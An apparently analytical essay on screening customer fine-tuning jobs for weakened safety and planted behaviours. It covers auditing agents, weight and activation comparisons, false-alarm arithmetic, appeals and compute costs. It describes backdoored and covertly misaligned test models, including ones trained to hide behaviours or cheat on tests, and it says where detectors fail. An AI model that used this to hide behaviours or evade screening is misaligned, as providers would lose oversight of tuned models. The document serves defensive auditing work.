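The customer in the protein job clearly had a legitimate purpose, but the agent found that the tuned model named diseases with unjustified confidence and would assess a protein's potential as a weapon when the base model refused. Its refusals on other subjects were intact. Flagging this job is a mistake if the check is meant to catch deliberate misuse. But a check for weakened safety should flag it, and the provider should tell the customer, because the weakness is in a field where it could matter a great deal.

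The standard benchmark would not have revealed this. The protein and Alpaca models both gave harmful answers to 7.33 per cent of its prompts, although one scored 6 and the other 2. The difference in scores came from questions the agent wrote after reading the protein file.

The teaching-code model is a similar case. Every request in its training file asked for vulnerable code and gave an educational reason. According to the agent's report, the tuned model also wrote vulnerable code, without a warning, for people who had asked for ordinary web forms. The model suits a lecturer who uses it only in class, but a colleague who borrows it to build a website could get vulnerable code without knowing it.

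The Kashmiri model answered harmful requests in Kashmiri instead of refusing, but the answers were mostly gibberish. A score of 4 and the agent's suggestion to add extra filters for Kashmiri both seem reasonable.

For Alpaca, the base model's harmful-answer rate was 5.33 per cent, so the increase is six or seven of the 330 requests and could easily be chance. In another audit, though, the agent pressed harder and got the same model to comply with a request the base refused. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong auditor can make even a harmless model misbehave, so a better agent could produce more false alarms. One remedy would be to give the base model the same number of attempts and score only the difference.

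The agent also scored some harmful jobs too low. Its report on the emergent-misalignment model correctly described systematically insecure code and an 11 per cent rate of harmful answers, but it gave the model a score of 8, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 9. The subliminal-learning model got a 6, the same as the protein model, although it did slightly better than its base on the benchmark. The agent has to use one number to express how bad the behaviour is, whether the customer meant it and how sure it is. A provider would learn more by asking for the three separately.

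### Giving the agent a readout to test

Egler and colleagues expect detection to improve if the agent also gets internal tools, including model diffing. A token readout could do some of what the training file does now, by suggesting what to ask about. Suppose a shop's file of support conversations includes a few that praise one airline:

1. Before the audit, the provider compares the two models' weights or activations and stores the readouts.
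2. The agent groups related words and notices an airline's name beside "miles" and "lounge".
3. It searches the training file for those words and finds 12 conversations among 8,000.
4. It writes travel questions that don't mention the airline and puts each to both models several times.
5. It reports that the tuned model recommended the airline in 14 answers out of 20 and the base model in 2.

The readout alone couldn't show that the model's answers had changed. If step 5 had shown no difference, the agent could have recorded the airline as a trace of the training data and moved on. Step 3 covers cases like the whale-watching company, whose training file would explain why whales appear in the readout.

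The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* already works partly this way. It is instructed to form hypotheses from the readouts, question both models and then reconsider its hypotheses, without access to the training file.

Kocher and colleagues gave the same type of agent the token list from Diff Mining. The agent described the training more accurately with this list than it did with activation differences, whether the training data was pure or mixed with up to twice as much general text. On models with planted biases, a single pass produced words related to about a third of the biases. An output comparison may therefore be the better first source of hypotheses for varied customer files.

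### When readouts fail to help

An agent with good evidence may still investigate poorly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit to it. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool, but did not have the model's training file. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

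With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Its success rate was highest, at 58.0 per cent, with a tool that had a second language model write many varied openings for the test model to continue, without looking inside the test model. Tools that did look inside raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by almost four points on those given the tougher training against confessing. These internal tools read the tuned model without subtracting the base, so their results are only indirect evidence about model diffing.

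In one case, an internal readout worked just as in the hypothetical airline example. The hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. When given a readout of features related to AI governance, the agent asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues also identify three reasons a useful tool may not help an agent. First, the agent may not use it; agents never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Second, the tool may distract the agent; agents that read summaries from another auditing program asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. Third, the agent may fail to turn a clue into a hypothesis. In one case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, and a readout pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests,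 but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code.

To reduce all three problems, a provider could run the comparison for every job instead of leaving that choice to the agent. It could then filter out common words and meaningless directions, and require the agent to test each remaining theme on both models and record the result.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested methods that compare each AuditBench model with its base. One method keeps only the largest component of each weight difference, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, to isolate the planted behaviour. It brought substantial gains on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but stayed near the baseline on models that had learned from example conversations. The second result is discouraging for screening customer fine-tunes, because customers' supervised files usually consist of example conversations.

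### Making the tuned model describe itself

The provider can also use the weights to add an adapter that makes a tuned model report what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred models with known behaviours from one base, then trained a single adapter that made each of them describe its own behaviour when asked. The provider can attach this adapter to any later model tuned from the same base. The agent then gets a sentence describing the behaviour, so it doesn't have to form a hypothesis from a list of words.

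An AuditBench agent with this tool succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Shenoy and colleagues reported 53 per cent for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58 per cent for their own tool, which would reduce the lead to one point.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on nine models with covert malicious fine-tuning, without showing it the training files. A summariser reduced the models' descriptions to five guesses. One of the guesses was right in 57.8 per cent of attempts, and the method caught seven of the nine models at least once. This result isn't comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2 per cent, because all nine models had the same kind of attack and the test included no harmless fine-tuning jobs.

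False alarms are the adapter's main weakness. It tends to report behaviours from its own training that the model it is attached to doesn't have, even when that model is the untouched base. Including harmless models in its training may make it more cautious, but in one comparison doing so also cut the rate at which it described real hidden behaviours from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. An agent should treat the adapter's reports as hypotheses to test, as it would a readout.

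*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* also produces sentences, but directly from the difference between two models' activations. It tests guessing-game and emergent-misalignment models, which had narrow training and a known purpose. The paper leaves broader fine-tunes to future work.

None of these experiments gave one agent the training file, both models and a comparison of the models' internals, and then counted false alarms on harmless jobs. Egler and colleagues could not have run this test on their 13 models, because OpenAI does not release tuned weights. OpenAI could run it, and outside researchers could repeat the 13 jobs on an open model. If the test included many more than five harmless jobs, auditing each job twenty times with the internal comparison and twenty times without it would show whether the comparison improves detection or only causes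 more false alarms.

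## Setting the threshold and handling flagged jobs

Every successful fine-tuning job changes the model, so a difference between the tuned model and its base is not evidence of harm, and a large difference is only weak evidence. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, ranked models by the overall size of the weight change. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless model, the harmful one had changed more only 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The provider therefore needs something to judge the change against, such as the customer's file and stated purpose, earlier harmless jobs, or a control model.

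### The file and the stated purpose

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) separates the behaviour a fine-tuning job was designed to teach from side effects outside that objective. A provider can sort its findings the same way. The reviewer checks whether each theme in a readout or an agent's report would be expected from the training file or the job's stated purpose, and lists those that would not as unexplained changes.

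To review a flagged job, the provider needs the training file, a sentence from the customer about the model's purpose, and a written description of what the comparison found. If the job trains the model on a narrow subject, the provider can also check the stated purpose against that description. The agent in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* could often work out the subject of the training without seeing the training file. If such an agent describes medical advice and the customer declared a cooking assistant, the provider can ask the customer about the mismatch.

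A change that the training file explains can still be unacceptable. A file full of helpful answers to harmful requests fully explains why the tuned model gives such answers, so the provider has to check separately whether its terms allow the behaviour. A vague purpose such as "customer support" could explain almost any change, while reinforcement fine-tuning files explain little. Many small changes will also be unexplained. Most of them are unimportant, but the provider can't tell from the file which ones are unusual.

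### Earlier harmless jobs on the same base

Past jobs can show what is unusual. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every vocabulary item by how strongly a model's weight change acts on it. The rankings for two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of one base had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what the ranking showed came from the base model. Khilar corrected for this by comparing each token's score with its scores in a handful of harmless fine-tunes:

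z = (score in this job − average in harmless jobs) / standard deviation in harmless jobs

Suppose "the" scores 8 in a new job and averages 7.5 in harmless jobs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 0.5. If "whale" scores 3 but averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 5, and it moves to the top of the list. In a comparison on three backdoors, the corrected scores identified the trigger every time and the raw scores never did. The models had at most half a billion parameters and had all learned one artificial task, so the correction seems more likely to carry over to other models than the success rate.

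A provider can turn any such score into a false alarm rate with a formula from Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. If n harmless past jobs are available and k of them look at least as unusual as the new one, then

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 past jobs are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. Flagging every job with p of 1 per cent or less should flag at most 1 per cent of harmless jobs. With n past jobs, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so this threshold needs at least 99 past jobs. The 1 per cent limit holds only on average over possible sets of past jobs. A provider has one set, and if it is an unlucky one, the false alarm rate will exceed 1 per cent for as long as the provider uses it.

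The new job must also have been trained similarly to the past ones. When Khilar trained harmless models at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step), two of six set off false alarms. Rescaling every weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms. Adapter size matters even more. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) set a threshold that separated harmless from backdoored adapters of rank 16. The same threshold flagged every harmless adapter at rank 32 and caught no backdoors at rank 8. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) identified training objectives perfectly within one training method but concluded that each method needs its own calibration.

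The provider knows all these settings, so it can limit each comparison to past jobs that used similar ones. Rare combinations of settings will have few past jobs, so the provider could train some harmless models with those settings for comparison.

A perfect test score doesn't rule out false alarms when the test includes few harmless jobs. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calibrated a detector on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models. The detector then made no mistakes on 50 new harmless and 50 new backdoored adapters per base. But no false alarms in 50 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6 per cent. The harmless test adapters also came from four of the eight datasets used in calibration, so they don't test how the detector handles a customer's unfamiliar task.

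Even a well-calibrated comparison with past jobs measures only how unusual a job is. The Kashmiri and protein models from the auditing-agent tests would probably stand out on a service where most customers train support chatbots. If most past jobs weakened refusals slightly, another job that did so would look normal. The provider can detect that problem only by comparing the tuned model's refusals with the base model's.

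Bao and colleagues add harmful reference models to the harmless ones. Their method, TRACE, averages the weight changes of models trained to comply with harmful requests to get a vector C. It does the same for models trained to refuse or to do ordinary tasks, to get N. It then finds the non-negative amounts c and n that make cC + nN as close as possible to the new job's weight change, and scores the job as

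s = c / (c + n)

If the best fit is c = 0.3 and n = 0.6, the score is about 0.33. Four to eight reference models of each of the three types were enough. On test data unlike the reference data, TRACE ranked the harmful model higher in nearly every pair. The score follows the share of harmful examples much more closely than their number, so a few harmful examples in a very large file may barely change it.

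TRACE did much worse on a type of harm missing from its reference models. On backdoored models, it ranked the harmful model higher in only 23 per cent of pairs, well below chance. Adding backdoored models to the references raised this to 72 per cent.

### A control model

A control model shows what the same training would have done without the suspicious part. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same prompts, in the same order and with the same seed, and changed only the answers to harmful prompts, from compliance to refusal. The TRACE score rose with the share of harmful prompts when the model learned to comply and stayed much lower when it learned to refuse. The score therefore depended on what the model learned to do, so a customer who trains a model to refuse abusive requests should not be flagged just because the training file contains them.

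*CANARY* (2026) reports a similar test of a detector that uses internal activations. The detector identified training on harmful medical advice but performed at chance for a harmless legal persona and for random tokens. When Bao and colleagues tried a version of the detector on their own models, it ranked the harmful model higher in only 66 to 73 per cent of pairs. A provider should repeat such tests on its own base models before relying on a published result.

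For a customer's job, the provider doesn't know which answers to replace. It could replace all of them with the base model's own answers, but the control would then lack the skill the customer wanted, and the comparison would show that skill along with every other difference.

A control becomes practical once the provider has a specific suspicion. In the airline example, the provider could delete the 12 conversations that praise the airline, retrain with the same seed and repeat the travel questions. If the airline now appears in 2 answers out of 20 instead of 14, those conversations caused the preference. If nothing changes, the cause may be spread across examples that the provider didn't think to remove. Each test requires another training run, so controls suit the few jobs still in doubt after other checks.

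### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful, and runs the auditing agent on all of them. At the 56.2 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false alarm rate that Egler and colleagues measured, the agent would flag about 6 of the harmful jobs and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 18 would be right.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. If a share h of all jobs is harmful, D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

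share of flags that are right = hD / (hD + (1 − h)F)

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on h. With 100 harmful jobs in 10,000, more than a third of the flags would be correct, but with only one harmful job, about 1 in 180 would be.

With 10 harmful jobs, half the flags would be right only if the false alarm rate fell to about 0.056 per cent, or 1 harmless job in 1,800, without any loss of detection. The agent is far from this, since its detection fell to 6.2 per cent when Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms. A comparison with past jobs would need about 1,800 of them just to produce a p as small as 0.056 per cent.

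Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate problem in intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and only a few got as low as 1 in 1,000.

False alarms are also more common for some kinds of harmless activity than for others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector that ranked attacks above harmless activity 88 per cent of the time. At a threshold that caught 80 per cent of attacks, it flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless records but 39 per cent of the harder harmless cases. If 2 per cent of the records were attacks, the detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one.

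Some legitimate fine-tuning jobs are hard to screen, such as those in medicine, security and the classification of abusive language. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 jobs are of this kind, and the agent wrongly flags 10 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of the rest. The total is again close to 100 wrong flags, but about half of them fall on 5 per cent of the jobs. The few customers who submit these jobs would have to explain themselves repeatedly.

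### How little the 1 per cent figure rests on

The agent's false alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 100 audits. Even if those audits had covered 100 different harmless jobs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, or about 3 to 540 wrong flags in the example above.

The 100 audits covered only five models, 20 times each, which is much weaker evidence than audits of 100 different models. Auditing Alpaca 20 times shows how much the agent's scores for Alpaca vary, but very little about other customers' jobs. Even if 45 per cent of harmless jobs were of a kind that the agent nearly always flags, a random sample of five would include none of that kind about 5 per cent of the time. Egler and colleagues also deliberately included difficult cases, so the rate on everyday jobs may well be lower than 1 per cent.

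The threshold of 9 also came from the same audits used to measure the result. A provider should set its threshold on one set of jobs and measure the false alarm rate on another. It can do this before the check affects anyone, by running the check silently on a few months of real jobs and having people review the jobs it would have flagged.

The 56.2 per cent figure has a similar limitation. It weights eight attacks equally, but the agent caught some much more often than others, so the detection rate on a real service would depend on which attacks customers tried.

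### Screening in two stages

A provider can reduce the number of wrong flags by first running a low-compute internal comparison on all 10,000 jobs and sending only the 1,000 highest-scoring ones to the agent. A person then reviews the jobs that the agent flags.

The next table again assumes that 10 jobs are harmful and that the agent performs as Egler and colleagues measured. It covers two assumed values for the number of harmful jobs that the first stage passes on.

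| | Agent audits every job | First stage passes on 8 of 10 harmful jobs | First stage passes on 5 of 10 harmful jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs the agent audits | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful jobs the agent flags | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmless jobs the agent flags | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 5% | 31% | 22% |

If the first stage passes on 8 harmful jobs, a person has about 14 flags to review instead of 106, and nearly a third of them are right. But the two harmful jobs that the first stage missed go straight to release, and no later stage can recover them. Even a perfect agent and a perfect reviewer could catch only 80 per cent. The overall detection rate is the product of the stages:

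first stage × agent × person = 0.8 × 0.562 × 0.9 = 0.40

where the 0.9 assumes that the reviewer confirms nine out of ten correct flags.

The multiplication also assumes that the first stage and the agent miss jobs independently. The agent still flags 5.6 jobs if it would have missed the same two that the first stage missed, but only 3.6 if it would have caught both. The lower figure is a real possibility because a first stage that examines the model's internals may well miss different jobs from an agent that reads the file.

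The false alarm rate may also rise, because the harmless jobs in the top tenth are the most unusual ones. If the agent wrongly flagged 3 per cent of them, that would be 30 false alarms, and about 13 per cent of its flags would be correct.

The provider has to set two thresholds, one for sending jobs to the agent and one for the agent to flag them. Lowering the agent's threshold would help little. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1 to 5 per cent would increase detection only from 56.2 to 60.1 per cent, adding about 0.3 correct flags and 40 wrong ones. Sending more jobs to the agent could be more useful. If auditing the top fifth brought in one more harmful job, the agent would flag about 0.6 more harmful jobs and 10 more harmless ones, but this would require 1,000 extra audits.

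The ranking should use more than one method. If the first stage used only TRACE with its original references, most backdoored jobs would rank below most harmless ones, and the agent would rarely see them. A provider could fill half the places in the agent's queue using a TRACE-style score and the other half using readouts with unusual words, comparing each result with those from past jobs that used similar settings.

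The provider can't use real jobs to measure how many harmful ones the first stage misses. In the first example, the 9,000 jobs that skip the audit include only two harmful ones, so auditing 100 of them at random would almost certainly find neither. The provider has to submit harmful test jobs and count how many reach the agent. It needs a fair number of them, because if 24 out of 30 reached the agent, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent.

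### Responding to a flag

When most flags are wrong, a flag should start an investigation. The reviewer needs the training file, the readout, the agent's report, and both models' answers to the same questions. The reviewer can then choose among four responses.

When the file doesn't explain a change, the natural first step is to *ask the customer*. The provider holds the model back, describes what it found and asks whether the customer intended it. A dishonest customer can invent an answer, so the provider should trust only what it can check against the file and the model's behaviour.

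*Restricting the model* suits a problem confined to one subject, language or group of users. The provider could limit the lecturer's model, which writes insecure code, to university accounts and add a warning to each answer. If the service lets customers loosen the filters, the provider could withdraw that option for this model.

*Monitored release.* When the evidence is weak and the possible harm is modest, the provider can release the model and monitor the prompts it receives, for example with Zhong and Raghunathan's weight-based monitor. The provider should set an end date for the monitoring and decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the model. Otherwise a customer could remain under suspicion indefinitely because of one odd readout.

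Before refusing to serve a tuned model, the provider should be able to reproduce the harmful behaviour, show that the base model doesn't share it, and confirm that its terms forbid it. A high score alone doesn't justify refusal. If the possible harm is grave, such as help with a weapon, the provider should hold the model back while it investigates.

The provider should count a flag against the customer's account only after a person has confirmed the violation. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a whole organisation can lose access after repeated policy violations, and OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which stands for one end user. If unconfirmed fine-tuning flags counted towards penalties like these, a hospital or security firm that trained many models could lose its account through false alarms alone.

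### Appeals

*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that even very accurate mass screening is bound to produce many false positives, and that these affect people's rights, including the right to an effective judicial remedy. Being unable to deploy a chatbot is much less serious than being stopped by the police, but a provider that screens every customer's fine-tunes will also wrongly flag some of them. It should therefore have an appeal process ready before it turns the check on.

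Some customers in the forum threads described earlier had a defensible reason for their data and found nobody to review it. An appeal route could work like this:

1. The customer receives a message naming the behaviour, with a few example answers and any training lines that seem responsible.
2. The customer replies with an explanation, a corrected file or evidence of a legitimate use.
3. A person who did not make the first decision reviews the case and can order a fresh audit or a control model.
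4. The provider answers by a stated deadline and keeps the tuned model until then, so that a successful appeal doesn't require retraining.

Detailed messages can also help a dishonest customer adjust the next attempt. The provider can leave out the score and the threshold, and share further evidence only with customers whose identity it has verified.

Each successful appeal also confirms a false alarm on a real job, and the provider can add that job to its set of harmless past jobs. Successful appeals will undercount false alarms, though, because some customers will give up or go elsewhere.

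### When training weakens safety by accident

Accidental weakening needs a different threshold, partly because it is probably much more common than deliberate misuse. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs weaken the model's refusals enough to matter, and a check for this has the same 56.2 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false alarm rate. It would flag 1,124 jobs correctly and 80 wrongly. About 93 per cent of its flags would be right, but the provider could not have a person review all 1,204.

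So the response should be largely automatic. The provider sends the same harmful requests to both models, reports the two refusal rates to the customer, and blocks release only if the tuned model's rate falls below a published minimum. The provider needs to send enough requests to tell a real change from chance. It would need roughly 2,200 per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5 to 7 per cent, if it treats the two sets of answers as independent. The 330 in the agent's benchmark are too few to detect a change that small.

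*DataShield* (2026) found that, after harmless fine-tuning, models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and their internal score for recognising harm rose slightly, but they had become more inclined to comply. If this holds generally, the provider may be able to restore the refusals without retraining the model from scratch, because the model can still recognise harmful requests.

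*DataShield* proposes filtering out the training examples responsible. The provider could offer to retrain without those examples, or with some refusals added to the file. For the shop whose support conversations never include a refusal, a few hundred polite ones might be enough, and the provider could check by running the same requests on the retrained model. The customer did nothing wrong, so none of this should count against its account. Charging for the repair would discourage customers from accepting it.

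## Compute cost and delay for every job

A provider can estimate most of the compute that screening will need before building anything. Running a model with N weights on one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Some large models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights on any one token, so for them N counts only the active weights.

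Training takes two to three times as much compute per token as a forward pass alone. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* divides the work on each weight matrix into three equal steps, which together take 6N operations per token. The forward pass computes the matrix's output. The backward pass then computes how the error depends on the matrix's input and how it depends on the weights. Training an adapter leaves the original weights frozen, so it skips nearly all of the third step and takes slightly more than 4N. These counts leave out the work of comparing positions in attention, which can be significant for long documents but is tiny for texts of five tokens.

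### The same comparison on small and large jobs

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* processes 50,000 tokens. If N is 100 billion and the provider has stored the base model's results, this takes

50,000 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁶ operations

Training an adapter on 3 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the comparison adds about 0.8 per cent. In general, for a comparison of c tokens and a training job of t tokens, the added share is

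2Nc / 4Nt = c / 2t

for an adapter, and c / 3t if training updates all the weights. N cancels out, so the share is the same for small and large models. It depends only on the length of the job.

| Training job | Tokens trained on | Added by ADL, all weights trained | Added by ADL, adapter trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample job record | 1,700 | 980% | 1,470% |
| 100 examples of 250 tokens, three epochs | 75,000 | 22% | 33% |
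| 2,000 examples of 500 tokens, three epochs | 3 million | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 30,000 examples of 6,000 tokens, one epoch | 180 million | 0.009% | 0.014% |

The last row is the size of a dataset for writing up medical consultations. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found that rank-8 adapters still matched full fine-tuning on this dataset.

The high percentages look worse than they are because they represent little compute. Suppose a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip. The comparison then takes 25 GPU-seconds, which costs about 2 cents at a round price of $3 per GPU-hour. Actual prices in late 2026 depend on the chip and the contract, and the dollar amounts for GPU time below scale with them.

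Arithmetic also accounts for little of the time a small job takes. OpenAI's sample job tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 1,700 tokens and took 916 seconds. Training on that many tokens would take under two GPU-seconds even for a model with 100 billion active weights, and GPT-4.1 nano is presumably much smaller. Nearly all of the job's time must have been spent on queueing, loading, checking and saving.

Loading the tuned model could easily cost more than the comparison itself. At two bytes per weight, 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 can hold. If a provider reserves eight GPUs for a minute to load the model and run a comparison that takes 25 GPU-seconds, it pays for 480 GPU-seconds, or 40 cents. It is therefore cheapest to run the comparison while the tuned model is already in memory for the existing safety evaluation.

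### Which methods fit into every job

The next table applies the same assumptions to other methods, for a model with 80 layers, a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. It includes only the tuned model's computation.

| Work for one job | Tokens processed | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose an adapter and decode the directions | none | under 1 second |
| Diff Mining | 30,000 | 15 seconds |
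| Trigger search, first quarter of the layers | 150,000 | 19 seconds |
| ADL averages | 50,000 | 25 seconds |
| ADL steering at all five positions | 160,000 | 80 seconds |
| *For comparison: training an adapter on 3 million tokens* | *3 million* | *50 minutes* |
| Calibrate the *Watch the Weights* monitor | 27.5 million | 3.8 hours |
| Delta-Crosscoder, without the dictionary's own training | 200 million | 28 hours |
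| *Watch the Weights* audit with a million transcripts | up to 375 million | 52 hours |

A provider could run everything above the training row on every job. ADL can take half the time shown, because it reads only the middle layer and the provider can stop the model there. The trigger search takes little compute because every prompt begins with the same sentence, which the provider processes once before adding each vocabulary item in turn.

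Steering takes more compute than the averages because the provider must find the right strength by trial. The figure assumes that the provider tries eight strengths at each position and generates 20 answers of 200 tokens for each trial. The real time is probably longer because a model generates answers one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently. A second language model also has to judge whether the answers are coherent. A provider could reasonably compute readouts for every job and steer only where they look unusual.

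The methods below the training row cost more than training, so they suit a few jobs at most. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated their monitor on 50,000 conversations and usually had the model write 50 new tokens for each. The table assumes that the conversations average 500 tokens. Each tuned model has its own directions, so the provider would have to repeat the calibration for every model it wanted to monitor. For the open-ended audit, Zhong and Raghunathan cut each of a million transcripts to 1,500 characters, or about 375 tokens of English. A provider might spend 52 GPU-hours, or about $156, on a model that will advise hospital patients, but probably not on a shop's chatbot.

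### Decomposing the weights

Weight comparisons process no text, so their cost depends on the size of the matrices. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the count for a full decomposition is

8,192³ ≈ 550 billion operations

and for the shortcut with a rank-16 adapter it is

2 × 8,192 × 16² + 16³ ≈ 4.2 million operations

before constant factors in both cases. The shortcut needs about 130,000 times less work. The 160 writer matrices of an 80-layer model come to under a billion operations, which an ordinary processor can finish in about a second. Turning the directions into words takes more arithmetic than finding them, because each direction needs a score for all 150,000 vocabulary items. With four directions per writer, that is still only 1.6 × 10¹² operations.

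Without an adapter, the provider has to decompose the full matrices. All 160 would take about 9 × 10¹³ operations before the constant factor. Even with a factor of 20, the total is less than a fifth of the operations in the activation comparison. It could still take much longer, since a full decomposition has many steps that depend on one another and leave a GPU partly idle. A provider that needs only the top few directions can compute just those with an approximate method.

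Mixture-of-experts models are harder to screen because the comparison has to cover all the weights, not only the active ones. Thinking Machines Lab trained a separate adapter on every expert and divided the total rank by the number of experts active at once, which was eight, so a total rank of 16 gives each expert rank 2. If each of the 80 layers has 128 experts, the shortcut is still quick, but decoding both signs of every direction produces more than 40,000 word lists. Reading them would take far more work than computing them, so the provider would have to merge them automatically before a person or a language model looked at them.

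The shortcut should also work for reinforcement fine-tuning, where small adapters should be enough even for long jobs. Thinking Machines Lab found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and argued that each scored answer teaches the model only about one bit of information.

### One loaded copy as both models

With an adapter, each affected matrix turns its input x into

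y = Wx + γB(Ax)

where γ is the adapter's constant. Leaving out the second term gives exactly the base model's result. A server can therefore load W once and run each text with and without the second term, so it never needs a second 200-gigabyte copy.

Adapters are small enough to keep many in memory together. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, so a rank-16 adapter has about 48 million. These take up roughly 100 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the base model. Common serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang can handle requests for several adapters in one batch. A provider could load the base once for 50 jobs and run the same 10,000 short texts through each customer's adapter in turn.

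This arrangement lets the provider test its code before training. Every entry of B normally starts at zero, so the tuned model and the base are identical before the first step. If the comparison finds a difference at that point, the fault is in the provider's code. Both runs also have to use the same numerical precision, or δ will contain rounding differences unrelated to the customer's data.

If training updated all the weights, the provider has to load a full second model, at least while it processes the texts. Reusing the base model's stored results then saves more, because the provider doesn't need both models in memory at once.

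### Costs paid once for each base model

For ADL, the provider needs to store only five average vectors from the base model, about 80 kilobytes in all, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Diff Mining compares scores position by position, so the provider has to store all of the base model's scores. With 30,000 positions and 150,000 scores per position, they take up about 9 gigabytes, which is still easy to store.

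Fitting the J-lens takes much more computing, because it needs 8,192 backward passes for every text. These passes need only the error's dependence on the activations, so they take about 2N operations per token. For 300 passages of 128 tokens the total is

300 × 128 × 8,192 × 2N ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

or about 44 GPU-hours. With 1,000 passages of that length it would be about 146. Running the base model on 200 million tokens to train a dictionary adds 28 hours, plus the dictionary's own training. The TRACE score described earlier needs 12 to 24 reference models, which at 3 million tokens each would take 10 to 20 hours to train.

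Together these come to several hundred dollars at the assumed price. A provider with 10,000 jobs on one base would pay a few cents per job. The spending stays useful for as long as the base model is offered. GPT-4.1 will have been available for about 21 months when it shuts down, and OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. The salaries of the people who build and test the check will probably be many times these computing costs.

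### The price of an audit

The auditing agent costs much more than the internal comparison. Egler and colleagues' agent, which had the training file and could query both models, took about 24 turns over several minutes and cost about $1 per audit. Their average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the audit added less than 1 per cent to the cost.

The $120 is an average for researchers' test models, some of which were trained for ten passes over their data, and real customers may spend much less. The $1 is for a set of tools that caught far fewer harmful jobs than the full set. The full set costs more, though Egler and colleagues don't say how much. Part of the extra cost comes from running 330 benchmark prompts on both models. If a prompt and its answer average 400 tokens, that takes 264,000 tokens, or about 11 cents of GPU time. Summarizing the whole file gets more expensive as files get longer,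 but so does the training job.

The dollar figure also reflects the 2025 price of Claude Sonnet 4. A provider would now choose a newer model, which could have a different price and run longer investigations, so the provider should measure the cost again. A provider that uses its own model as the agent pays for the computing instead of the public price.

Some fine-tuning jobs cost less than the audit. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. A $1 audit would have cost more than five times as much. The provider can't simply exempt such small jobs, because this one was enough to make the model answer most harmful requests.

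A minimum charge of a dollar or two per job would cover the audit. It might annoy students and hobbyists, but few businesses would notice. Alternatively, the provider could delay the audit until the customer first tries to use the model. Customers train some models only to compare loss curves and never prompt them, so those models don't need an audit.

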